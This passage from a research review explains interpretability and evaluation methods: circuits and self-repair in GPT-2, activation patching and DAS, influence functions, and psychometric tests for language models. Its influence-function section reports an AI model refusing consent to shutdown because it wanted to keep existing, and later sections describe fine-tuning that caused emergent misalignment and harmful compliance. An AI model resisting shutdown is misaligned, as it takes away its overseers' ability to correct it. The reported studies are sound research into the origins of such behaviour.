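3. The last group, the name movers, copy the name that still has their attention, which is "Mary".

When Wang and colleagues disabled every head outside the circuit, the model's preference for the right name kept 87% of its strength. The circuit also led to a prediction. If the model rules out a name because it is repeated, repeating "Mary" should cause mistakes. With an extra sentence about Mary, the model preferred "John" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. Lindsay had asked for tests like this, in which an explanation is used to predict the result of a new experiment. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these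 sentences without knowing the circuit.

The circuit did less well on a stricter test. If the circuit is complete, removing some of its heads should do the same damage to it as to the whole model. This was roughly true for randomly chosen heads. But an algorithm that searched for the worst cases found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit's preference and the model's, or 87% of the original preference. The model must therefore have been using something that the circuit left out. A simpler circuit that omitted several groups of heads matched the model's preference more closely than the full circuit did, so matching the model's output is not enough to show that a circuit is complete.

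### Other parts take over

When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads started copying the name instead. Some of these backup heads had done little copying before. The researchers suspected, but did not test, that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

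Jonas and Kording's microprocessor experiment left this problem open because a chip has little of the redundancy found in brains. Language models have a lot. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite later work by Rushing and Nanda, who found that such self-repair is usually partial and varies from one input to the next. The paper compares it with an experiment on zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region stopped the birds from singing properly, but when researchers destroyed the region, the birds recovered.

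Disabling the name movers does change the output by only 5%, so the measurement is correct. But because of self-repair, this doesn't mean that they contribute only 5% in a normal run. The researchers noticed the discrepancy because they already had strong evidence that these heads mattered. Someone who began by disabling heads could have missed the name movers.

### What should replace an activation?

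A researcher who removes an activation has to replace it with something, and the choice can change the result. The simplest replacement is zero, but Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the activation's usual average. They instead used its average over sentences with the same grammar but three different names. This keeps information about grammar and removes information about which name is repeated. An average over the original sentences would have kept the fact that one name is repeated, which the model needs for the task.

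For causal tracing, Meng and colleagues used noise three times as large as the normal variation in the numbers that represent words, so the model was processing something that no text would produce. Patching from a real sentence about another landmark avoids this problem, but then the result depends on which landmark the researcher picks. According to Hu and colleagues, Zhang and Nanda found that patching results can change with both the method of corruption and the measure of success. Researchers face a similar choice when they pick a comparison group for a drug trial. A patching study should report whether its conclusion holds with a different replacement, as Meng and colleagues did for several kinds of noise.

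### A successful patch through an unused path

Researchers often believe that a feature occupies a direction in activation space rather than a whole component. Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced by Geiger and others in 2023, trains a direction so that patching along it changes the model's answers in the intended way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that DAS can find a direction the model does not normally use, and they gave an example small enough to calculate by hand.

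Their network takes a number x, computes three hidden values, and adds them up with different weights:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The third value passes the input to the output unchanged, so the two are always equal. The first value has no effect on the output. The second would have an effect, but it is always zero.

Suppose the network is processing the number 1, so h = (1, 0, 1), and a researcher patches in the third value from a run with the number 5, where h′ = (5, 0, 5). This gives (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as it should.

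To patch along a direction v of length 1, the researcher replaces only the part of h that lies in that direction:

h(patched) = h + [(h′ − h) · v] v

If v = (0.71, 0.71, 0), an equal mixture of the first two values, its dot product with the difference h′ − h = (4, 0, 4) is 2.83. Multiplying v by 2.83 gives (2, 2, 0), so the patched activation is (3, 2, 1). The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

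This patch also works perfectly, although it doesn't change the third value. The first value differs between the two runs, and the patch carries that difference into the second value, which can affect the output. The second value is zero in every normal run, so no input could produce (3, 2, 1).

Makelov and colleagues found what looked like the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John. They patched in activations from sentences with the two names swapped. Replacing all the neuron activations in one MLP block slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name, but replacing them only along a single direction from DAS weakened it by 47%. At least three quarters of the dimensions in that block cannot affect its output. When the researchers removed those dimensions from the direction, the effect fell from 47% to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the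 same test, with its effect falling only from 141% to 127%, where anything above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

This may also explain what Hase and colleagues found. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a ROME edit, so an edit could succeed by activating an otherwise unused path, whether or not the layer stores the fact.

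### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They argued that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a good description of a model's representations will often include some of those directions. They tried to show that Makelov and colleagues' test would classify even the third hidden value in the toy network as an illusion. They removed the part of that value's direction that cannot affect the output, patched along the rest, and got an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

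That figure comes from using the remaining vector, (0, 0.4, 0.2), without rescaling it. The patching formula requires a length of exactly 1, and this vector is shorter. Once rescaled, it gives an output of 5 again, so the third value passes the test. The suspicious direction passes too, because removing the ineffective part leaves both directions pointing the same way. The toy network therefore shows how an unused path can become active, but not whether the test detects this. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction between the network's two directions artificial, because rotating the coordinates that describe the hidden values swaps the directions' roles.

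Wu and colleagues make a stronger case against the experiments. The direction in the MLP block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. The 47% figure measures the change in the gap between the two names' logits. If a model gives the right name a probability of 50.5% and a patch lowers it to 50.25%, the gap falls by half but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended this measure by arguing that several parts of a model often share a task, so three parts that each closed half the gap would together change the answer. Wu and colleagues also objected to an experiment on facts that trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may produce only one answer, and nobody had tested it on other facts.

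The two groups disagree more about terminology than about practice. Both found that the residual stream carries a strong signal for the position of the names and that the MLP block carries hardly any. Neither would accept the MLP direction as the place where GPT-2 represents that position. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) followed the advice of Makelov and colleagues by patching in the residual stream. It also chose directions for their statistical independence from one another rather than for the size of their effects, which makes a patch less likely to combine values that never occur together.

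### Fitting an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS, tries to establish what an important part of a network computes by comparing the network with a simple algorithm. For Mary and John, the algorithm might first work out whether the repeated name came first or second, and then output the other name. Researchers match the algorithm's intermediate variable to some part of the network. They then run the algorithm and the network on one sentence, but replace the variable's value and the matching part's activity with those from another sentence. Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of the interventions tried in which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

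Wu and colleagues matched the position of the repeated name to one direction in GPT-2's residual stream with about 70% accuracy. When they searched single attention heads in the same layer, accuracy was 0%. The two heads that Wang and colleagues had identified in that layer reached less than 20% together, and accuracy kept rising as Wu's team added the layer's other heads. So a circuit of a few heads with clear functions may be a simplification, even for this well-studied task.

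The answer depends on the choice of mediator. In the drug example, the mediator is aspirin, which is known before the study starts, but researchers studying a language model have to choose one. In the study of gender bias, the attention heads with the largest effects were in GPT-2's middle layers, while the neurons with the largest effects were at the very beginning of the model. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of neurons, heads, directions or circuits as a hypothesis to test. Sparse autoencoder latents are another option, with the weaknesses already described.

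The definition of causal abstraction does not limit how complicated the mapping between algorithm and network may be. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can fit any network to any algorithm. Intuitively, a sufficiently powerful mapping can perform the algorithm's computation itself. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about human preferences has the same structure, since any reward fits any behaviour if the observer may choose any planner.

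Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear translations, as DAS does. In doing so, they assume that networks represent their variables linearly, and Hewitt's experiments give some reason to doubt that they always do. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow, but testing a fitted translation on new sentences gives some protection, because one that has only memorised its training examples should fail.

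In 2025, Aaron Mueller and others released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare methods on two tasks: finding circuits and finding where a model represents a given variable. DAS did best at locating variables, while sparse autoencoder latents did no better than plain neurons. This fits the earlier results for known concepts, because researchers must name the variable before they search for it, and DAS can then train on examples of it.

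### Can a computation move to another prompt?

If part of a model represents "add these numbers", copying its activation into a prompt that asks for subtraction might make the model add. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested this in three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, on simple tasks such as arithmetic with clock times. It used attention heads that had passed three common tests: disabling the heads hurt performance on the task, a simple classifier could read information about the task from their activations, and putting their original activations back in the same prompt restored performance.

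One head in the Qwen model looked especially promising. Removing it along with four others made the right answer to time questions about 6.5 times less likely, while no other task suffered nearly as much. Restoring the head's activation while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from disabling it. Quirke then copied its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.21. When he instead copied an activation from a prompt that asked for the same computation as the target, the corresponding increase was 1.34. The head had carried general information about the other prompt, and nothing showed that it carried the instruction to add.

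None of the heads Quirke tested this way transferred a computation cleanly, though he ran the full test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. The same kind of intervention did work when a prompt left the task unclear. Adding a known "function vector", an activation pattern that represents a task, raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80%, but the same vector could not override an explicit instruction to do something else. The models may therefore contain a portable "add" signal that this method cannot detect, or the signal may be spread over parts that Quirke did not test.

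His results are still a problem for the way researchers often describe attention heads, because a head can be necessary for addition without being where the model represents addition. Similarly, a transistor can be necessary for running Donkey Kong without being specific to that game. His comparison with a prompt that requires the same computation takes little work, and without it the first result would have looked like a discovery.

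### Written reasoning as a mediator

A mediator can also be text, such as the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Developers want to know whether the answer depends on that reasoning. Suppose a user adds a hint that the answer is B, and the model switches to B without mentioning the hint in its reasoning. Researchers can keep the hint but insert the reasoning that the model wrote when it had no hint. If the model still answers B, the hint has a direct effect that does not pass through the text. They can also remove the hint and keep the reasoning that the model wrote with it, which measures the indirect effect.

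In 2023, Tamera Lanham and others at Anthropic ran related tests by cutting a model's reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. On some tasks the answers often changed, while on others they depended little on the reasoning. The mediator in these tests is readable text, so researchers don't need to search for a direction or fit an algorithm. The older difficulties remain, because reasoning with a planted mistake may be unlike anything the model would write, and a model that normally relies on its reasoning may correct the mistake and still give the original answer.

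## Did influence functions from robust statistics trace behaviour back to training data?

An influence function estimates how a fitted model would change if one of its data points counted for slightly more or less. The estimate is accurate for simple regressions, but in deep networks it usually predicts poorly what happens when researchers remove the data point and retrain. Researchers kept the formula but reinterpreted what it measures. On language models, it can rank training examples well enough for researchers to strengthen or weaken an unwanted behaviour, although methods that need less computation often do nearly as well.

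### How far one data point moves an estimate

Robust statistics studies how badly a few odd measurements can distort a result. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, measured how fast an estimate changes when a data point gains a little weight, which is essentially the derivative of the estimate with respect to the data. For an average, this rate grows without limit as the point moves away from the others, so one wild measurement can ruin the result. The rate stays bounded for a trimmed average, which discards the most extreme values.

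Hampel was comparing ways of making estimates. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, turned to the data points themselves and proposed a measure of how much each one contributes to a fitted regression, so that statisticians could examine the most influential points. But Cook (1986) thought Hampel's curve might be "more of a hindrance than a help" as a foundation for this kind of diagnosis.

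Machine-learning researchers use the formula for diagnosis too. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss over n examples:

R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

Write θ̂ for the weights at the minimum. The derivation has four steps:

1. At the minimum, the gradient (the list of slopes of R with respect to each weight) is zero, so ∇R(θ̂) = 0.
2. Give one example z a small extra weight ε. The minimum moves to θ̂ + Δ, where ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.
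3. For a small Δ, ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) is close to HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how each slope changes as each weight changes.
4. Solving for Δ gives Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

Removing the example means setting ε to −1/n. The effect on any other quantity f, such as the loss on a particular answer, is then

change in f ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

For example, the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 have an average of 4, which is the θ that minimises the mean of ½(zᵢ − θ)². With this loss, H is 1 and the gradient for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The formula predicts that removing the 10 will change the average by −6/5, or −1.2. The real change is −1.5, because the other four numbers average 2.5. With n numbers, the prediction is always (n − 1)/n of the real change, so the error is small in a large dataset.

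The Hessian matters more in a regression. If the model is y = θx, the Hessian H is the average of x², and a point's influence on θ is its x times its error, divided by H. A point therefore moves the slope further when the data as a whole constrain it only weakly.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, that there is only one minimum for a retrained model to reach, and that the Hessian, H, has an inverse. Deep networks usually violate all three. Many sets of weights fit the data about equally well, and which one training finds depends partly on the random starting point. Developers often stop training before it reaches a minimum, to save money or avoid overfitting. The loss is often flat in some directions, which leaves H without an inverse, or curves downwards in others. The size of H is also a problem, since it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries for a model with 52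 billion weights.

### Good results in small models

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the method to deep learning. They avoided computing the whole Hessian by using algorithms that need only its product with a vector. Where the curvature was unsuitable, they added a constant to the Hessian's diagonal, which is known as damping. In a logistic regression that classified handwritten digits, the predicted effects of removing training examples closely matched the real ones. In a small image network with 2,616 weights that had not reached a minimum, the correlation between predicted and real effects was still 0.86 for the 100 most influential examples.

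Koh and Liang (2017) used influence functions to trace a model's mistake to four patients in its training data. They trained the model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital, but left only four children under 10 in the data, three of whom had returned. The model then made mistakes about many other children. Its coefficients did not reveal the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child. Influence functions, applied to one of the mistakes, showed that each of the four children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

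That model was also a logistic regression, where the assumptions hold. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested larger networks. On handwritten digits, the correlation with retraining was 0.95 for a small network like Koh and Liang's, but only 0.24 for the much deeper ResNet-50. Without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the small network's correlation fell to 0.41. This fits the theory, because the derivation requires the loss to curve upwards, and the penalty makes it do so more. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training images, the correlation was below 0.15 for both test images they tried.

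Retraining was also an unreliable standard on ImageNet. When Basu and colleagues trained the network a little longer without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change of that size can easily hide the effect of removing one image in 1.2 million. They suggested removing groups of examples instead.

### An accurate answer to a different question

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) divided the gap between influence-function estimates and retraining into five parts. The two that came from calculation errors were small. The other three arose because influence functions estimate something other than the result of retraining. Retraining starts from the original random weights, whereas the formula describes a small change around the trained ones. The formula also includes damping, which holds the weights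 near their current values. If the first round of training stopped early, much of the change in a retrained model can come from the extra training.

Bae and colleagues worked out which question the formula does answer, and called the solution the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let θ̂ now be the trained weights, whether or not they are at a minimum. The PBRF is the θ that minimises

(average change in predictions on the training data) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ̂‖²

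In other words, the model should do worse on the example z while changing its predictions and weights as little as possible. The matching formula replaces H with G + λI, where G is an approximation to the Hessian with no negative eigenvalues and I is the identity matrix. In the example with five numbers, G is 1, so a damping of λ = 0.5 turns the predicted change of −1.2 into −1.2/1.5, or −0.8. That is further from the real change of −1.5, but it is a good estimate of how the average would change if something held it near 4.

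On handwritten digits, the influence estimates for a simple network had a correlation of −0.55 with retraining from scratch and 0.98 with the PBRF. For the deeper ResNet-20, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.81. Later work such as *Steering by Influence* (2026) accepts the interpretation that influence functions approximate the PBRF rather than retraining.

The new interpretation gives researchers a well-defined target for their calculations, but someone investigating a model's behaviour usually wants to answer the old question of whether the model would still behave that way if its developers had left out certain documents. Bae and colleagues argue that many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, do not need an exact answer. They may be right, but a high correlation with the PBRF cannot show this, so each use needs its own test.

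### Why did the assistant object to being shut down?

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the formula to language models with up to 52 billion weights. Their approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and estimates its curvature from two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. The team checked the estimates against the PBRF because retraining would have taken too much compute. In this check, EK-FAC did better than gradient similarity, a simpler method that compares the gradients of two texts and leaves out the Hessian.

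In one example, Grosse and colleagues searched for the pre-training text that most influenced an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. The assistant had said it wanted to continue existing and learning. In a model with 810 million weights, the top passages shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the answer but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. In the largest model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a lonely computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. The researchers concluded from this and similar cases that such role-playing comes from imitation rather than sophisticated planning.

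The passage about Hal makes that explanation plausible but doesn't establish it. The researchers did not remove such stories and retrain the model, and they analysed pre-trained models smaller than the one behind the assistant. Influence was also spread across many passages, so even if the ranking is right, no single story was responsible. In the eight cases they plotted, no passage had an influence above 1, so adding another copy of it would multiply the answer's probability by less than 2.7.

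### Tests with known causes

Researchers test these rankings in two main ways. Retrieval tests check whether a method ranks examples already known to be relevant near the top, and retraining tests check whether it predicts the effect of changing the training data. One retraining test, the linear datamodeling score, uses many models trained on random subsets of the data and measures how well the summed influences predict the order of the models' losses. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) applies it to GPT-2 with 100 random halves of a dataset.

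BM25, a common baseline for retrieval, is a search-engine formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), BM25 does better than gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and worse on others.

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the clearest failures. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 20 harmful examples mixed with 230 harmless ones, and the model then complied with about 90% of harmful requests, compared with 0.5% after training on harmless examples alone. The harmful examples were clearly the cause, yet three influence methods ranked a harmful example first at most 7.3% of the time, no better than choosing at random. Comparing the model's internal representations of the texts put a harmful example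 first 98% of the time, although only about half of the top 20 were harmful. Li and colleagues did not test EK-FAC, so some of the failure may be due to the approximations they used. They also argue that influence functions have a deeper problem, because a large change in a model's weights need not change its behaviour much.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence methods by combining retrieval with retraining. They trained models like GPT-2 on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that had a certain property, such as the use of "himself" in "The boy hurt himself". They then chose test sentences that only the model trained on the full data handled correctly, and checked whether influence methods ranked the removed sentences among the most influential.

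The results depended heavily on the property tested. For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences were ones the researchers had removed. For words like "himself", the figure was at most 30%, while BM25 scored 100%, probably because such sentences can be identified by the words themselves. BM25 tied with the best influence method on one other grammatical property and did worse on the remaining two. For facts, no influence method exceeded 35%. In a model trained on Wikipedia, about two thirds of the top sentences for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two names.

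Some of these apparent misses were reasonable. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn which pronoun belongs with "boy", even though it contains no "himself". The comparison with BM25 on facts is less favourable to influence functions than it looks. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by how much more each supported the right answer than a wrong one. When they ranked by support for the right answer alone, BM25 did much better on facts, and influence functions did worse on two of the grammatical properties.

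### Finding the data behind emergent misalignment

An investigator can create a similar contrast by comparing a model's good and bad answers. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) did this for emergent misalignment in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 7B on wrong career advice, which made about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. They estimated how much each training example had contributed, removed some of the examples and trained again, repeating each experiment 12 times. Retraining is an important check because the web documents that activated persona features did not reliably cause misalignment in fine-tuning.

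| Which 20% of the examples they removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random examples | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Least harmful according to a safety classifier | about 47% |

Removing the examples that the classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference. The influence scores also predicted misalignment across the whole dataset. When the researchers trained models on only a tenth of the examples, the most influential tenth produced about 20 percentage points more misalignment than a random tenth, and the least influential tenth produced about 20 points less.

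This is good evidence that the scores at least partly reflect cause and effect. But lowering the rate from 45% to 40% is a weak repair compared with OpenAI's further training on harmless examples. The scores also worked best on the model that produced them, so developers cannot simply compute them once on a small model and reuse them.

The test is easier to pass than one based on the original formula, which predicts the effect of removing a single example. When a fifth of the data is removed, highly ranked examples only need to matter more, on average, than the rest. The inverse Hessian also added little here, since gradient similarity did nearly as well without it, but it seems to matter more for pre-training data, where both Grosse's and Sindlinger's teams found gradient similarity weaker.

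Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, also changed the formula, replacing the loss on a particular answer with the activation of a direction that stands for a concept such as "evil". They then filtered four datasets that mixed harmless and misaligned examples, and retrained Qwen2.5-7B. Their method worked best on all four. They also tested a much simpler score, the dot product of the direction with an example's activations, which is essentially a linear probe applied to the training data. In many cases it did about as well as ordinary influence functions, and it took 57 seconds instead of 1,161 to process 1,000 examples.

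The choice among the many available methods can affect who gets the blame or the credit. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim about the data, even after other methods have given negative results. Retraining without the suspected data is much harder to manipulate, and for small fine-tuning datasets it takes little enough compute to be routine.

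## Do psychological tests measure anything in language models?

AI researchers have borrowed two tools from psychometrics, the science of designing and checking psychological tests. Larger chatbots score consistently on personality questionnaires, but their scores lack the structure found in human scores and mostly fail to predict what the models do. Item response theory, which estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty, has worked better because it requires far fewer assumptions about the test-taker.

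### Reliability, validity and invariance

A test is reliable if its measurements are consistent. People who agree that they are talkative, for example, should also tend to agree with other statements that describe an extravert. The usual measure of this consistency is Cronbach's alpha. For k statements that vary equally and have an average correlation of r,

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Psychologists usually accept a Cronbach's alpha of 0.7 or more. Ten statements with an average correlation of 0.3 give an alpha of 0.81. But 60 statements with an average correlation of only 0.1 give 0.87, so a long test can look reliable even if its statements have little in common.

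Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Psychologists can't measure intelligence directly, so they compare test scores with other test results and with outcomes. Scores on a new intelligence test should agree closely with scores on established ones (convergent validity) and less closely with measures of other traits (discriminant validity). They should also correlate with outcomes that intelligence ought to affect (criterion validity). The most widely used personality tests measure the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites long-term studies in which these scores predicted people's mortality, divorce and success at work.

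A test has measurement invariance if it works the same way in different groups. If an arithmetic question is about baseball scores, pupils who have never seen the game may do worse on it than others who are equally good at arithmetic, because the question partly measures knowledge of baseball. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) points out that psychologists check for such problems even when they take a questionnaire from one human population to another.

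### Consistent answers from larger chatbots

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 statements and one with 44, along with 11 tests of related things such as aggression and creativity. Calculating correlations between test scores requires many test-takers, so the researchers had each model simulate 1,250 by combining 50 short self-descriptions, such as "I like to remodel homes", with five ways of introducing a statement and five ways of presenting the possible answers. They asked each question separately so that earlier questions could not affect the answer.

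Models trained to follow instructions did far better than models trained only to continue text. Alpha ranged from −0.55 to 0.67 for PaLM 62B and averaged in the mid to high 0.90s for its instruction-tuned version. The average correlation between the two questionnaires' scores for the same trait was zero in Llama 2 70B, 0.82 in its chat version and 0.90 in GPT-4o. In GPT-4o, that correlation was on average 0.48 higher than the correlations between different traits, a difference that exceeded the researchers' threshold of 0.40.

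All the variation in these scores came from the prompts, so the results show that a model can play a character consistently. The tests of aggression and creativity were questionnaires too, so a model could pass by knowing which descriptions of people go together. Serapio-García and colleagues suspect that the mechanisms that help models understand language also help them imitate personality. We can learn little from these results about how a model behaves without an assigned character.

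### The human pattern was missing

Sühr and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a questionnaire that about a million people had answered online. Some of its statements describe a trait, such as extraversion, and others describe its opposite. To measure the tendency to agree with any statement, the researchers reversed the scores for the opposite statements and subtracted their average from the average for the others. Someone who answers consistently gets about 0, and someone who strongly agrees with everything gets 4. People averaged close to 0, GPT-4 scored 0.6, and the other two models scored 1.5. GPT-4's score was higher than that of 89% of people.

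The researchers then gave the models a 60-statement questionnaire, with 100 short character descriptions as prompts. People's answers fall into five groups, one for each trait, but no model's answers did. On an index where 0.95 counts as a good fit, the five-trait structure scored at most 0.58 for GPT-4, 0.36 for GPT-3.5 and 0.32 for Llama 2. Human answers can also miss this standard, and those to the earlier questionnaire scored only 0.71. The difference between people and GPT-4 was clearer when the researchers modelled each trait separately and divided it into three narrower parts, which raised the fit from 0.79 to 0.90 for people but lowered it from 0.78 to 0.55 for GPT-4.

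Llama 2 had an alpha of up to 0.94, higher than the human figure of 0.87, even though the five-trait structure fitted its answers badly. Alpha measures reliability only if a single trait lies behind the answers, and calculating it does not test whether one does. This helps to reconcile the two studies, because Serapio-García and colleagues concentrated on reliability and correlations, while Sühr and colleagues examined the structure itself. Sühr and colleagues suggest that PaLM's higher scores may also be due to the longer questionnaire or a better ability to simulate people. However, Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024), in *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours*, could not recover the five-trait structure from OpenAI models' answers either.

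Models' answers also show some familiar problems of human questionnaires. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Salecha and others that found a human-like bias towards socially desirable answers. The order of the questions may also affect the scores, since Llama 2's alpha was 0.85 when Sühr's team asked each question in a new conversation, but 0.94 when its previous answers remained in the conversation.

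### Do the scores predict behaviour?

A questionnaire would be useful for safety if it could replace some of the expensive tests of a model's behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found that models' Big Five scores were stable but did not consistently predict their behaviour. For most tasks, the relationships between scores and behaviour matched those expected from research on people only 45% to 57% of the time.

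The Big Five may be a poor choice for this purpose, since even in people a broad trait's correlation with a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore also tried questions about particular behaviours, which predict what people do much better, with a correlation of about 0.47. Instead of rating "I see myself as someone who is cautious", a model would rate "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". The researchers tested 11 models on four tasks. For three of the tasks, the average correlations between the specific questions and behaviour were:

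| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving in to social pressure | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Taking risks in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |

When the questionnaire and the tasks were in the same conversation, even the best Big Five traits correlated with behavior on these tasks at only 0.06 to 0.07. The specific questions predicted behavior as well as they do in people, but the models could still see their questionnaire answers while doing the task. Models also tended to adopt whatever policy the questionnaire asked them to evaluate. In separate conversations, which are closer to real use, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation overall.

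The result for social pressure shows that the questionnaire failed because filling it in changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict. The models' questionnaire answers were fairly similar in the two settings (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour was not (−0.02).

The fourth task measured stereotyped associations between words. When a model declared a stronger intention to avoid bias, its answers were more stereotyped, with a correlation of −0.66 in separate conversations. Kocielnik and colleagues consider this consistent with theory, because people who try to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern. But a developer who took the questionnaire at face value would have expected less stereotyping where there was more.

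Giving the models characters to play made their questionnaire answers more consistent between conversations, but did not restore the link between those answers and behaviour in any of the models that had lost it. Some of these failures could be due to the behavioural tasks. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) warns that researchers often lack independent evidence that such tasks measure the intended trait, and that some tasks are hardly more realistic than a questionnaire.

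### Putting models and questions on one scale

Item response theory gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, b. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

This is the curve that reward models use for choices between two answers, a descendant of Thurstone's model, with a question in place of one of the answers. Suppose model A has an ability of 0 and model B an ability of 2:

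| | Easy question (b = −1) | Medium question (b = 1) | Hard question (b = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 27% | 5% |
| Model B | 95% | 73% | 27% |

If A took a test of only easy questions and B took a test of only hard ones, A would score 73% and B 27%, even though A is the weaker model. Anyone who knew the difficulties could still work out both abilities correctly. In practice, researchers estimate abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that make all the observed answers most probable. This requires some overlap, such as a few models that took both tests, because otherwise a high score could come from either a strong model or an easy test.

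Researchers can also use the formula to shorten a benchmark. A question that a model is almost certain to get right reveals little about its ability. In a Rasch model, the information from a question is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when the difficulty equals the model's ability but only 0.045 when B answers the easy question. A hundred well-matched questions therefore measure B about as precisely as 550 easy ones. To choose them, researchers first have to estimate the difficulties from other models' answers to the full benchmark.

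The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks into one measure. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the result is harder to interpret because its units have no meaning outside the index.

Item response theory does not require a model to have a human kind of mind. It estimates how difficult questions are from the models' own answers, and assumes only that the questions fit a common scale, so that those harder for one model are also harder for the others. A personality questionnaire, by contrast, relies on a theory, based on studies of people, about which answers belong together, and that theory has to hold for models before their scores mean anything.

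### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave such a scale a familiar unit: the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits the curve

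log [p / (1 − p)] = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's probability of success, t is the human time in minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how quickly its success declines as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, the value of t at which p is one half, is 2^(α/β). If α were 6 and β were 1, the horizon would be 64 minutes, and the model would succeed on 73% of 32-minute tasks and 27% of 128-minute ones. The horizon is a human time, not a measure of how long a model can work by itself. When models complete a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

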